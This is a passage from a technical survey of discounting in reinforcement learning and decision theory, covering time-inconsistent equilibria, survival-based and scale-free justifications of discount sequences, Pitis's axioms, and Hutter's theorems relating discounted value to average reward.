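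Gan and colleagues also prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the worst-case running time of any exact algorithm grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even if g(t) equals a constant γ up to step T and 0 afterwards. The result depends on writing T in binary, since a number with 30 binary digits can represent a billion steps of backward induction. It has little to do with conflict between selves, because the proof starts from the equally hard problem of planning for a known number of steps with one constant γ.

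An approximate equilibrium, in which no self can gain more than ε by deviating, needs weaker assumptions. The algorithm finds a time after which g(t) stays within a narrow enough band, treats it as constant from there, and works backwards as before. The faster g(t) settles, the less computation this takes. Cutting off distant rewards would not be enough, because it would still leave infinitely many selves, each responding to the ones after it.

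### Policy iteration can go round in circles

A natural way to compute an equilibrium is to guess a policy for all later selves, find each self's best response, use those responses as the next guess, and repeat. This fails in the repair example because the guesses cycle. If the guess is that all later selves repair immediately, each self's best response is to wait, and once waiting is the guess, the best response is to repair immediately.

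Cao and Wang smooth the responses by adding a small bonus for randomness, λ times the entropy of the policy. A self then shifts probability gradually between actions as their values change, instead of jumping from one to another. This lets them prove that an equilibrium exists, even with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. Letting λ shrink to zero gives a randomised equilibrium of the original problem.

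The smoothed procedure converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium if discounting is strong enough, but it may not converge for far-sighted agents, whose discounting is weak. Cao and Wang construct a two-state process with only one smoothed equilibrium, where the procedure nevertheless ends up alternating between two other policies.

A smaller λ reduces the smoothing error, which is of order λ(1 + |ln λ|). But in the bound, each round multiplies the remaining error by a factor proportional to 1/λ. If λ is too small, this factor exceeds 1 and the bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

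### A method without a value function

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, avoid learning values. Their method applies to continuous-time problems with a fixed end and builds on Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical condition for optimal control.

The method has two stages. The first trains a neural network policy by simulating many runs and adjusting the network to raise the discounted reward. This policy is only a rough guide. To choose an action at a given time and state, the second stage simulates more runs from that point, using the discount weights of the self that is deciding. It estimates the marginal value of the state by averaging, over these runs, how a small change in the state would affect the discounted reward. It then picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state, weighting the effect by this marginal value.

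Ko and Huh tested three problems. The first is steering a system towards a target, with discount weights that come from an uncertain risk of termination. These weights are time-consistent, but the best action depends on the time. The second is the Merton problem with hyperbolic discounting, in which an investor decides how much to consume and how much to invest in risky assets. The third is using a resource that changes randomly, with a hyperbolic parameter that varies over time. In the second and third problems, the goal is to find the equilibrium policy.

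The comparison methods were PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use a model of the environment; PINN, which fits a neural network to the equation for the value function; Deep BSDE and its variant BSVIE, which fit networks to a related backward equation; and the first stage of Ko and Huh's method alone. The table gives each method's mean absolute error against a reference policy, on scales that differ between columns.

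| Method | Target, fastest early discounting | Merton, consumption | Merton, investment | Resource, linear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.539 | 0.268 |
| PINN | 1.11 | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.264 |
| Deep BSDE or BSVIE | 0.195 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 1.29 |
| First stage only | 0.038 | 0.232 | 0.312 | 0.115 |
| Both stages | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.00000006 | 0.006 |

The two-stage method had the lowest error in every reported setting. The comparison with PPO is weak evidence about discounting, since PPO has no access to the simulator's derivatives. In the fairer comparison, with the first stage alone, adding the second stage cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3 in the target problem, about 67 for consumption and 16 to 18 in the resource problem. In the standard Merton problem with power utility, the best share to hold in risky assets doesn't depend on discounting, so the tiny investment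 error is less impressive than it looks.

The method needs a differentiable simulator or a learned model of one. All three problems end at a known time, so the tests do not cover agents that run forever.

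## Justifying one discount sequence over another

A time-consistent agent keeps the proportions between its weights as it ages, but this requirement doesn't determine what the weights should be. One way to choose them is by the probability that the agent will be running when each reward arrives.

### The chance of still running

Suppose γ_k is proportional to the probability that the agent is still running at step k. An agent that has reached step k stops before step k + 1 with probability 1 − γ_(k+1)/γ_k. If this risk is the same at every step, the weights are geometric and the risk is 1 − γ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives constant risk as a case in which geometric discounting is appropriate. For quadratic weights, γ_(k+1)/γ_k is k/(k + 2), so the risk is 2/(k + 2), which falls as k grows.

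| Discounting | Risk of stopping after step 1 | After step 100 | After step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Sub-geometric | 53% | 5.3% | 0.50% |
| Quadratic | 67% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| Power, β = 3 | 88% | 2.9% | 0.03% |

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to an agent that goes through many episodes of random length. If the agent's actions don't influence the length H of an episode, the weight of step h is P(H ≥ h), the chance that the episode lasts at least h steps. An online platform can therefore estimate the weights from its records. If 400 of 1,000 visits lasted at least ten steps, it would estimate the tenth weight as 0.4. Conversely, every non-increasing sequence that starts at 1 and has a finite sum describes some distribution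 of episode lengths.

Mandal and colleagues extend the equivalence to regret, the reward a learner loses over many episodes compared with the best policy. The extension holds if the best policy, like the learner, doesn't know how long an episode will last, but their definition lets that policy depend on the length. Suppose episodes last one or three steps with equal probability, and the agent can choose between a reward of 0.5 at step 1 and a reward of 1 at step 3. Both options have a discounted value of 0.5, so a learner that picks either one has no regret under discounting. A policy that knew the length in advance would earn 0.75 on average.

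Under the survival argument, choosing the weights means estimating risk, and common choices of γ are poor estimates. With γ = 0.99, the agent would have about a 0.00004 chance of surviving another 1,000 steps. A designer who uses this value for a program that should run for a million steps needs another reason for choosing it.

The argument also fails if the agent's actions affect the risk. A robot that may drive off a ledge has a different chance of survival under each policy, so no single sequence of weights fits them all. The designer can instead put the risk into the environment by adding a permanent state in which every reward is 0. The zero point of the rewards then matters, because if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward while the robot is running, the rewards range from −1 to 0 and driving off the ledge becomes attractive. With fixed weights, subtracting 1 from every reward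 would not change the ranking of the policies.

Justifying quadratic weights requires a reason for the risk to fall with age. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) see no particular reason to expect this in most settings. In their example, a blackbird is waiting for raspberries that a flock of crows may eat first, and the crows don't become less likely to come because they haven't come yet. For a machine that wears out, the risk rises with age.

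### An unknown but constant risk

A constant risk can also produce a discount rate that falls over time, if the agent doesn't know how large the risk is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, offered this as an explanation for the time preferences that people show in experiments. Let time run continuously from 0, and let the hazard rate λ be the risk of stopping per unit of time. An agent that knows λ survives until time t with probability e^(−λt). Suppose that it doesn't know λ and gives it the prior density (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ), an exponential distribution with mean κ. The probability of surviving until t is then

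∫ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ)/(1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt), taken from 0 to infinity.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) applies to reinforcement learning the argument that uncertainty about the hazard rate can justify hyperbolic discounting. For any fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is the average of the exponentially discounted values over all hazard rates, weighted by the prior over those rates.

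An agent that has survived until time s has learned something about λ, because high hazard rates would probably have stopped it earlier. Its updated density is proportional to e^(−λ/κ) e^(−λs), which is again exponential, now with mean κ/(1 + κs). Putting this mean in place of κ gives the probability of surviving from s to t:

1/(1 + (t − s)κ/(1 + κs)) = (1 + κs)/(1 + κt).

This is the original weight 1/(1 + κt) times a factor that doesn't depend on t. The ratios between the weights therefore never change, so the agent is time-consistent. It becomes inconsistent only if it ignores its survival and restarts from the prior at every moment, which gives the sliding weights 1/(1 + κ(t − s)).

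In the earlier choice between $20 in week 156 and $50 three weeks later, with κ = 1 per week, the agent that restarts from the prior switches to the $20 by week 156. The agent that has updated for 156 weeks values the $50 at 50 × 157/160 ≈ 49.1 and waits for it.

Dasgupta and Maskin claim that Sozou's model predicts "just the opposite" of a preference reversal. In their example, someone plans to do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 instead of an eight-hour one on April 15. They argue that this person should become more determined to keep to the plan as April approaches, because survival has lowered the estimated hazard. But if a single risk would end everything, the relative weight of the two dates is the same in February as on April 1, because the February plan already takes into account that the choice matters only if the person reaches April. The claim would be correct if each task could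 disappear separately at the same unknown rate, because the survival of both is stronger evidence of a low rate.

Their own explanation of reversals assumes that rewards may arrive early. Waiting for the larger, later reward is attractive at first, partly because it might come soon. As time passes without it, this advantage shrinks, and the smaller reward can become the better choice. An agent that switches for this reason is responding to new information, so the switch is not evidence of inconsistent weights.

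Sozou's weights have an infinite sum, which is their main mathematical difficulty and the reason Mandal and colleagues exclude them. For a known hazard rate λ, the expected lifetime is 1/λ, and the exponential prior puts enough probability on rates near zero to make the average of 1/λ infinite.

A prior with less probability near zero solves this problem. In discrete time, let p be the constant but unknown probability of stopping after each step, with prior density 2p between 0 and 1. The probability that the agent is still running at step k is then

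∫ 2p(1 − p)^(k−1) dp = 2/(k(k + 1)), taken from 0 to 1,

which is the quadratic discount multiplied by 2. The falling risk 2/(k + 2) is therefore the agent's estimate of a fixed risk, and the machine doesn't have to become more reliable as it ages. With a uniform prior for p, the same calculation gives 1/k, whose sum is infinite.

The density 2p is pessimistic because it implies an average risk of two thirds per step. A more plausible prior for a well-built machine is proportional to p(1 − p)^(b−1) with a large b. The weights are then proportional to 1/((k + b − 1)(k + b)), which is the quadratic sequence starting at step b instead of step 1. For b = 1,000, the initial risk is about 0.2 per cent.

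All these priors allow for risks arbitrarily close to zero, and the survival argument supports a horizon that grows without limit only under such priors. If the designer instead knows that every step carries a risk of at least one in a million, the ratio of neighbouring weights never exceeds 0.999999, and the half-mass horizon never exceeds about 693,000 steps.

### No built-in time scale

Hutter's case for power weights doesn't depend on risk. Unlike a fixed lifetime or a geometric constant, they set no time scale in advance, because multiplying all dates by c multiplies all weights by the same factor:

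(ck)^(−β) = c^(−β) k^(−β).

Under a power discount, an agent at step 1 compares rewards at steps 10 and 20 in the same way as rewards at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The exponent β also stays the same if an engineer changes the length of a step, whereas a geometric discount needs a new constant. For example, if a robot acts ten times a second instead of once, γ = 0.9 per second becomes about 0.9895 per step.

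Hutter also finds a horizon proportional to age appealing, partly because k-year-olds usually don't seem to plan more than about k years ahead. In 2006, he recommended quadratic discounting in particular.

The designer still has to choose β, which sets the ratio of horizon to age. In 2003, Hutter asked for a ratio of ordinary size, since an unusually large or small one would again need justification. He was uncomfortable on theoretical grounds with restricting the horizon to any multiple of age.

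A more serious objection is that power weights make the agent's starting date matter. Suppose two quadratic agents know the same things and face the same situation, but one started 10 steps ago and the other 1,000. In the earlier choice between $1 now and $1.10 one step later, the first takes the dollar and the second waits. If neither the environment nor their chances of survival depend on age, the difference in their ages doesn't justify the different choices.

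It is also unclear when an artificial agent starts. Its clock could begin with the first training run, the installation of the finished program or the first task for a new owner. A copy could inherit the original's clock or get a new one. These choices don't affect how a geometric agent behaves, but they change how a power agent behaves.

Starting the clock at b instead of 1 makes a young agent less short-sighted, but it reintroduces a time scale. With quadratic weights and b = 1,000, the half-mass horizon is 1,000 steps at the start and 1,100 steps a hundred steps later, so it is almost constant at first. It becomes roughly proportional to the agent's actual age only when that age is much greater than b. The scale-free argument alone gives no way to choose b, but under the survival reading a larger b represents more prior evidence that the risk is low.

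### The universal discount

In 2003, Hutter preferred a discount that avoids even a fixed ratio of horizon to age:

γ_k = 2^(−K(k)),

where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k. In a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, these weights have a sum of at most 1. For most k, the weight is no larger than 1/k, and it is never smaller than a constant times 1/(k log² k). This resembles the near-harmonic weights, but with much larger values at numbers that have a short description, such as powers of ten.

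The effective horizon outgrows every computable function f. To see why, let g(k) = k + f(1) + … + f(k), where f takes non-negative whole numbers as values. A program for k becomes a program for g(k) if one adds instructions for computing g, which take some fixed number c of bits. The weight of step g(k) is therefore at least 2^(−c) times the weight of step k. The numbers g(t), g(t + 1), … are all different, and none is smaller than t + f(t). Adding up their weights gives

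Γ_(t+f(t)) ≥ 2^(−c) Γ_t.

For any ε below 2^(−c), the horizon H_t(ε) is longer than f(t) at every age t. This holds for f(t) = t^100 and for functions that grow much faster.

Hutter favours the universal weights because an agent using them can be made to imitate any more short-sighted behaviour. For every computable discount sequence, the universal weights are at least a fixed positive constant times that sequence's weights at every step. A designer who wants the agent to behave as if it used the smaller weights can scale down the rewards to match. Making up for weights that fall too fast is harder, because it requires rewards that grow without bound.

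No program can compute K for every number, so an actual agent can only approximate the universal discount. Changing the programming language can also multiply a weight by a large constant. At the ages an actual agent reaches, this constant may matter more than the growth of the horizon.

The weights also lead to strange preferences. The number 2^30 has a much shorter program than most numbers slightly below it, so the agent would often rather wait for a reward at step 2^30 than receive the same reward a few steps earlier. Raising the lower weights until the sequence never increases would remove this preference but make the sum infinite, because every step up to 2^30 would need at least the weight of step 2^30, and likewise for every higher power of 2.

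Hutter was unsure how much the choice matters. He thought any simple and sufficiently long horizon, such as 2^(2^16) steps, might work equally well, but also that the choice might be central to planning in any AI system.

### No discount at all

Shane Legg and Hutter wanted to define machine intelligence as an agent's performance across all computable environments. A definition with a free parameter such as γ would give a range of measures instead of one. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they consider weights of the form 1/k² more promising, but they ultimately use no discount. They observe that discounting both keeps the total reward finite and expresses a preference about when rewards come. Both can be left to the environment if its total reward never exceeds 1. The value of a policy is then the expected undiscounted sum of its rewards.

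This approach covers every discount sequence, because an environment whose reward at step k is γ_k r_k/Γ_1 never gives more than 1 in total. It also covers preferences that no sequence can express, for example when waiting is harmful in some situations and harmless in others. Lattimore and Hutter call the approach elegant, but note that explicit weights let whoever controls an agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

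A limit on the total reward gives every policy a value, but it doesn't ensure that a best policy exists. The earlier agent that can postpone a single payment of (k − 1)/k never receives more than 1, but without a discount it has no best time to collect. Lattimore and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the reward still to come to tend to zero uniformly over all policies. This requirement is a serious restriction for a designer, but less so for Legg and Hutter, who only need to score given agents.

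The limit suits some environments better than others. An earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, calls it fairly natural for an artificial game such as chess, where the winner can receive a single reward. In other environments, reward is an interpretation of what happens, and the paper suggests that a separate goal system, outside both the agent and the environment, would describe this more accurately.

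*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the definition into a practical test, notes that a tester also can't generally know whether a program will respect the limit. Geometric discounting would solve this problem, since a tester could stop a trial once the remaining rewards were too small to matter. But it would give the least weight to the late steps, when the agent has probably learned the most, so the paper uses undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length.

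If rewards can be negative, the plain sum needs a further condition. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also leaves discounting to the environment, but notes that rewards could alternate between −1 and 1 forever, in which case their sum does not converge. It therefore considers only environments in which every agent has a value between −1 and 1.

### Pitis's axioms

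Another approach derives the discount from requirements on rational preferences. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considers preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a state together with the policy the agent will follow from there. The table lists his assumption about time and his seven axioms, and shows which of them a quadratic agent satisfies.

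| Requirement | Meaning | Quadratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Markov preference | Preferences don't depend on the time or on earlier events | no |
| 1. Asymmetry | The agent never prefers p to q and also q to p | yes |
| 2. Negative transitivity | If p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r | yes |
| 3. Independence | Mixing p and q with the same chance of r doesn't change which is better | yes |
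| 4. Continuity | No prospect is so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else | yes |
| 5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions | Policies that lead to the same random process are equally good | yes |
| 6. Dynamic consistency | The agent ranks later policies the same way just before and just after an action, if it hasn't yet seen the result | yes |
| 7. Horizon continuity | Following policy A for n steps and then B becomes as good as following A forever, as n grows | yes |

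The first four axioms imply that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility U. With the next two, the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π has the form

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + φ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state, R(s, a) acts as a reward and φ(s, a) is a positive discount factor. This follows from dynamic consistency. The utilities before and after the action rank all later policies in the same way, including random mixtures of policies. Two expected utilities that do this can differ only by an added constant and a positive factor, which are R(s, a) and φ(s, a).

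The axioms don't require the discount factor to be the same everywhere. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and the agent can jump down but not climb up. Suppose that jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 if the agent jumps immediately, and 70 if it first takes one more step. With γ = 0.9, that extra step must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying on the middle path forever would be worth −20 instead of 0. For the high path, Pitis gets −30 instead of 50, which reverses the order of the two paths. He shows that no constant γ below 1 avoids this problem, but a separate factor for each action avoids it. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 give both required values, since 0.875 × 80 = 70 and 0.875 × 0 = 0.

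The discount factor can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as horizon continuity holds. Earlier work ruled this out because utilities would grow without bound if an agent repeated such an action forever. Pitis replies that a rational agent doesn't need preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same pawn move every turn.

A constant γ is still enough for an agent that acts optimally. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that keep the same optimal policy and give it values equal to the original utilities. But these rewards may not preserve the ranking of suboptimal policies, as the cliff example shows, and an agent that never finds the optimal policy has to choose among those.

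Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar result from preferences between histories, without assuming a Markov decision process. They add one axiom to the usual axioms of expected utility. Under this axiom, putting the same observation and action in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which may depend on the observation and action but must lie between 0 and 1. Together, the axioms give the same formula with a history in place of the later policy.

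Of Pitis's requirements, a purely time-based discount sequence fails Markov preference unless it is geometric. A quadratic agent's preferences in the same state can change with its age, as in the choice between $1 and $1.10. Pitis defends Markov preference partly as a restriction on how designers build agents, and shows how to satisfy it by including the relevant history in the state. For a discount sequence, the step number is enough. If the state includes the step number, the quadratic agent satisfies all the requirements, with φ equal to λ_t = t/(t + 1), the share of the mass that remains after each step. Whether the axioms allow quadratic discounting therefore depends on whether the state may include the agent's age.

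## Comparing discounted value with average reward in the long run

The average reward U_m is the mean of an agent's rewards over its first m steps, while the discounted value V_t is computed from the rewards from step t onward. If V_t converges to 0.9 as t grows, whether U_m also converges to 0.9 depends on the discount sequence.

In his 2006 paper, Hutter compares the limit of U_m as m grows with the limit of V_t as t grows. His results hold for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, so the environment doesn't have to be a Markov decision process and the agent doesn't have to act optimally. He assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic. In a random environment, the results apply to the expected rewards E[r_1], E[r_2], …, as seen from the start, because these also lie between 0 and 1.

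### The three limit theorems

Suppose that the weights never increase. Hutter proves the following:

- If U_m and V_t both have a limit, the limits are equal.
- If tγ_t/Γ_t stays bounded and U_m tends to α, then V_t also tends to α.
- If Γ_t/(tγ_t) stays bounded and V_t tends to α, then U_m also tends to α.

The ratio tγ_t/Γ_t is the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon. Roughly speaking, if the average reward converges, then so does the discounted value, provided the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age, and the converse holds if the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to age.

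Suppose every reward is 0 or 1. The average reward can converge to a number strictly between 0 and 1 only if runs of equal rewards become short compared with the agent's age. For the discounted value to do the same, the runs must become short compared with the effective horizon.

### Alternating rewards and growing runs

The average of the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … tends to 0.5. Under geometric discounting, the value is 1/(1 + γ) before a reward of 1 and γ/(1 + γ) before a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, it alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever. With quadratic weights, the value approaches 0.5 as the agent ages, and at step 99 it is only about 0.0025 away.

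The geometric value swings much more widely if the runs grow. If the agent receives one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average still tends to 0.5. A run of 45 ones begins at step 991, and with γ = 0.9 this run has more than 99 per cent of the weight, so the value is above 0.99. A run of 46 zeros begins at step 1,036, where the value is below 0.01. The quadratic values at these two steps are about 0.511 and 0.489, because the quadratic agent's half-mass horizon covers many runs.

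If each run is twice as long as the one before, the quadratic value swings between 1/3 and 2/3, just as the average does. A run that starts at step t ends at step 2t − 1 and contains half of the remaining quadratic mass, so the value is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 at the start of a run of ones and 1/3 at the start of a run of zeros. Only near-harmonic weights make the value converge here, because under them each run holds a smaller share of the remaining mass than the one before. The value approaches 0.5 slowly and is still about 0.512 after a million steps.

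| Rewards | Average | Geometric value, γ = 0.9 | Quadratic value | Near-harmonic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | tends to 0.5 | swings between 0.474 and 0.526 | tends to 0.5 | tends to 0.5 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | tends to 0.5 | swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | tends to 0.5 | tends to 0.5 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | tends to 0.5 |

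### From average to value

To prove that a settled average gives a settled value, Hutter rewrites V_t as a mixture of averages. Let δ_j = γ_j − γ_(j+1) be the drop in weight after step j, which is never negative. Since the weights tend to zero, each weight is the sum of all later drops, γ_i = δ_i + δ_(i+1) + …. Substituting this into the definition of V_t and collecting the terms with the same δ_j gives

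Γ_t V_t = Σ δ_j (r_t + … + r_j), summed over j ≥ t.

The rewards from t to j are the total up to step j minus the total before step t, so

V_t = (1/Γ_t) Σ δ_j [jU_j − (t − 1)U_(t−1)], summed over j ≥ t.

Let C_t = (t − 1)γ_t/Γ_t. The coefficients of U_t, U_(t+1), … add up to 1 + C_t, and the coefficient of U_(t−1) is −C_t. Therefore, if all averages from step t − 1 on are within ε of α, V_t is within (1 + 2C_t)ε of α. If tγ_t/Γ_t stays bounded, so does C_t, and the error tends to zero as ε does.

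For quadratic weights, C_t is (t − 1)/(t + 1), so the error is always less than 3ε. For geometric weights with γ = 0.9, C_t is 0.1(t − 1). The error bound is then 201ε at step 1,001, and it keeps growing unless the average converges fast enough to offset the growth in C_t.

### From value to average

The opposite direction is easiest to see for quadratic weights, where

U_m = 2(V_1 + … + V_m)/m − V_(m+1).

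We can check this formula one reward at a time. The reward r_k contributes t r_k/(k(k + 1)) to V_t for every t up to k. If k is at most m, these contributions add up to r_k/2, and doubling them gives r_k. If k is greater than m, the doubled contributions to V_1, …, V_m add up to exactly m times the contribution to V_(m+1), so the formula's last term cancels them. If V_t tends to α, its running average does too, so U_m tends to 2α − α = α.

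Hutter does the same for all other weights that never increase. He combines the values V_k, …, V_m so that every reward from step k to step m has the same coefficient. The rewards after step m leave a remainder of Γ_(m+1)/γ_m times V_(m+1), which he divides by the number of steps, m − k + 1. If m is at least 2k and Γ_t/(tγ_t) stays bounded, the coefficient of V_(m+1) after this division is bounded too. The average reward over the second half of the agent's life so far then tends to α. Repeatedly splitting the first half extends the result to the whole life.

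This theorem covers geometric discounting but is of little use there, because the value converges only if the rewards do. The recursion for the value gives r_t = (V_t − γV_(t+1))/(1 − γ), so if V_t tends to α, r_t also tends to α.

The two limits agree whenever both exist. If Γ_t/(tγ_t) stays bounded, this follows from the theorem just described. Otherwise, tγ_t/Γ_t is small at infinitely many ages. The mixture formula shows that V_t is close to the limit of the average at those ages, and since V_t has a limit, it must be the same one. This argument also covers the discount that alternates between geometric and near-harmonic stretches, for which both ratios are unbounded.

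### Power discounting as the boundary case

Neither condition on the horizon can be weakened. For every non-increasing discount sequence that violates one of them, Hutter constructs rewards for which the corresponding implication fails.

If tγ_t/Γ_t is unbounded, he uses rare bursts of reward, each covering about half of the discount mass that remains when it starts. With γ = 0.9, a burst needs only seven steps. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for seven steps in a row, starting at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward tends to 0, but its value rises to 0.52 at the start of every burst.

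If Γ_t/(tγ_t) is unbounded, the counterexample uses rare runs of rewards of 1 from step t to step 2t − 1. Under near-harmonic weights, a run starting at t = 1,000,000 has about 5 per cent of the remaining discount weight, and this share tends to zero as t grows. If the runs are far enough apart, the discounted value tends to 0, but the average reward is above 1/2 at the end of every run and falls below 1/4 before the next.

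| Discounting | tγ_t/Γ_t | Does a settled average guarantee a settled value? | Does a settled value guarantee a settled average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, sub-geometric | tends to infinity | no | yes |
| Quadratic, power | tends to β − 1 (1 for quadratic) | yes | yes |
| Near-harmonic | tends to 0 | yes | no |

Power discounting is thus the boundary case, in which average reward has a limit if and only if discounted value does. This is one of Hutter's reasons for recommending quadratic weights.

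The equivalence holds for every β above 1, but it concerns only whether the limits exist. When they don't, the two measures can swing by very different amounts. For the runs of doubling length, the value under power weights eventually swings between 1/(1 + 2^(β−1)) and 2^(β−1)/(1 + 2^(β−1)). These bounds are 0.2 and 0.8 for β = 3, but 0.498 and 0.502 for β = 1.01. An evaluator who computed only the value with β = 1.01 would probably conclude that the agent's performance had settled, although its average reward still swings between 1/3 and 2/3.

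### Why the weights must not increase

If the discount weights can rise, the discounted value and the average reward may converge to different limits. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and every odd step has weight zero. The discounted value is then 0 at every age, while the average reward tends to 0.5.

Hutter also gives a smoother example, in which the ratio of neighbouring weights tends to 1. The weights are

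γ_k = (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k²,

and the rewards come in runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, …. The waves of the cosine lengthen at the same rate as the runs, so the runs of ones always fall where the weights are low. Hutter gives the limit of the value as 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18. Integrating the weights over the runs gives 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34, so the printed formula seems to contain a slip. Either way, the limit differs from the average of 0.5.

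### Letting γ tend to 1

An older way to connect the two measures keeps the agent at step 1 and lets γ tend to 1. With t = 1, the mixture formula becomes

V_1 = (1 − γ)² (U_1 + 2γU_2 + 3γ²U_3 + …).

As γ approaches 1, the weight in this mixture moves to later and later averages, so if U_m tends to α, V_1 does too. By a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, the converse holds for bounded rewards. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, examine what can happen when neither limit exists. In one of their examples, the rewards are 0 from step k! to step 2k! − 1 for every k, and 1 at all other steps. The average keeps oscillating between about 1/2 and 1, while the discounted value oscillates only between about 3/4 and 1 as γ approaches 1.

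For a given reward sequence, raising γ toward 1 therefore gives the same two-way equivalence as power discounting. A power-discounting agent approaches the limit as it ages, using one fixed discount sequence, but no single γ below 1 reaches the limit.

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states, both limits exist and agree for every stationary policy. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the classical expansion behind this result. When γ is close to 1,

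V_1 ≈ average reward + (1 − γ) × bias,

where the bias measures how much total reward the agent gains or loses at the start compared with its long-run average. In the investment example, an agent that invests at once has a long-run average of 1 and a bias of −10, because it earns nothing for ten steps. Its value is γ^10, which is 0.904 for γ = 0.99 and 0.990 for γ = 0.999.

The discount factor γ must be closer to 1 in some environments than in others. Kakade's *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (2001) bounds the average reward of the policy that is optimal under discounting. The bound depends on how γ compares with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on where the process is.

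A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold up to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such policies exist in finite Markov decision processes. Grand-Clément and Petrik, in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), define a Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal and therefore has the best possible average reward. They prove that every finite process has such a factor. In the investment example, this factor is about 0.933, but it would be about 0.9993 if the investment took 1,000 steps to pay off instead of ten.

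Blackwell optimality is also stricter than maximising average reward. Investing at step 1 and investing at step 1,000,000 both give a long-run average reward of 1, but only the first is Blackwell optimal.

### When the best policy changes with γ

The equivalence for a fixed reward sequence does not extend to the best achievable value, because the best policy may change with γ or with the number of steps averaged. For example, suppose an agent earns 0 while it waits. When it stops waiting, it earns 1 per step for as many steps as it has waited, and 0 after that.

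Over m steps, the best plan is to wait for half of them, which gives an average of 1/2. Under geometric discounting, waiting for n steps has the value γ^n − γ^(2n). This value is at most 1/4, and it is near 1/4 when γ^n is close to 1/2. As m grows and γ tends to 1, the best average therefore tends to 1/2 and the best discounted value to 1/4. Hutter's theorems still hold, because under any single policy both U_m and V_t tend to 0.

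This example needs infinitely many states because the environment must keep track of how long the agent has waited. *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (Shvartsman, 2020) shows that the two limits can also differ under a compactness condition, which rules out unbounded state spaces. *On an example for the Uniform Tauberian theorem in abstract control systems* (2016) explains that the limits agree if one of the two best values converges uniformly, meaning at a common rate from all starting states. The waiting example violates this condition because an agent with j rewarded steps left can keep an average reward of 1 for j steps, and j can be arbitrarily large.

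### The case for maximising average reward

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* for dropping discounting and maximising average reward directly in continuing tasks. These are tasks with no natural end, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre.

Their main argument concerns agents that cannot represent every policy. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose an action for each state separately. But a neural network of limited size may have to treat some states alike. If it can't tell state A from state B, and turning left is better in A but worse in B, then no policy it can represent is best in both states, and the definition doesn't identify an optimal one.

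One could rank policies by a weighted average of their values over the states. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. If the agent's starting state is drawn with these frequencies, its state at every later step has the same distribution, so the expected reward at every step is the policy's average reward. The weighted value then equals the average reward for every γ. The same is true of any discount sequence with a finite sum, including the quadratic one, so this objective does not depend on the discount.

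The choice of γ can still matter. Common algorithms such as Q-learning pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which is a different goal from maximizing average reward. In Naik and colleagues' example, an agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a delayed reward of 2. Suppose both routes take five steps to return to the start, and the 2 arrives on the last of them. Going right earns 0.4 per step and going left only 0.2, but an agent with geometric discounting goes right only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.84.

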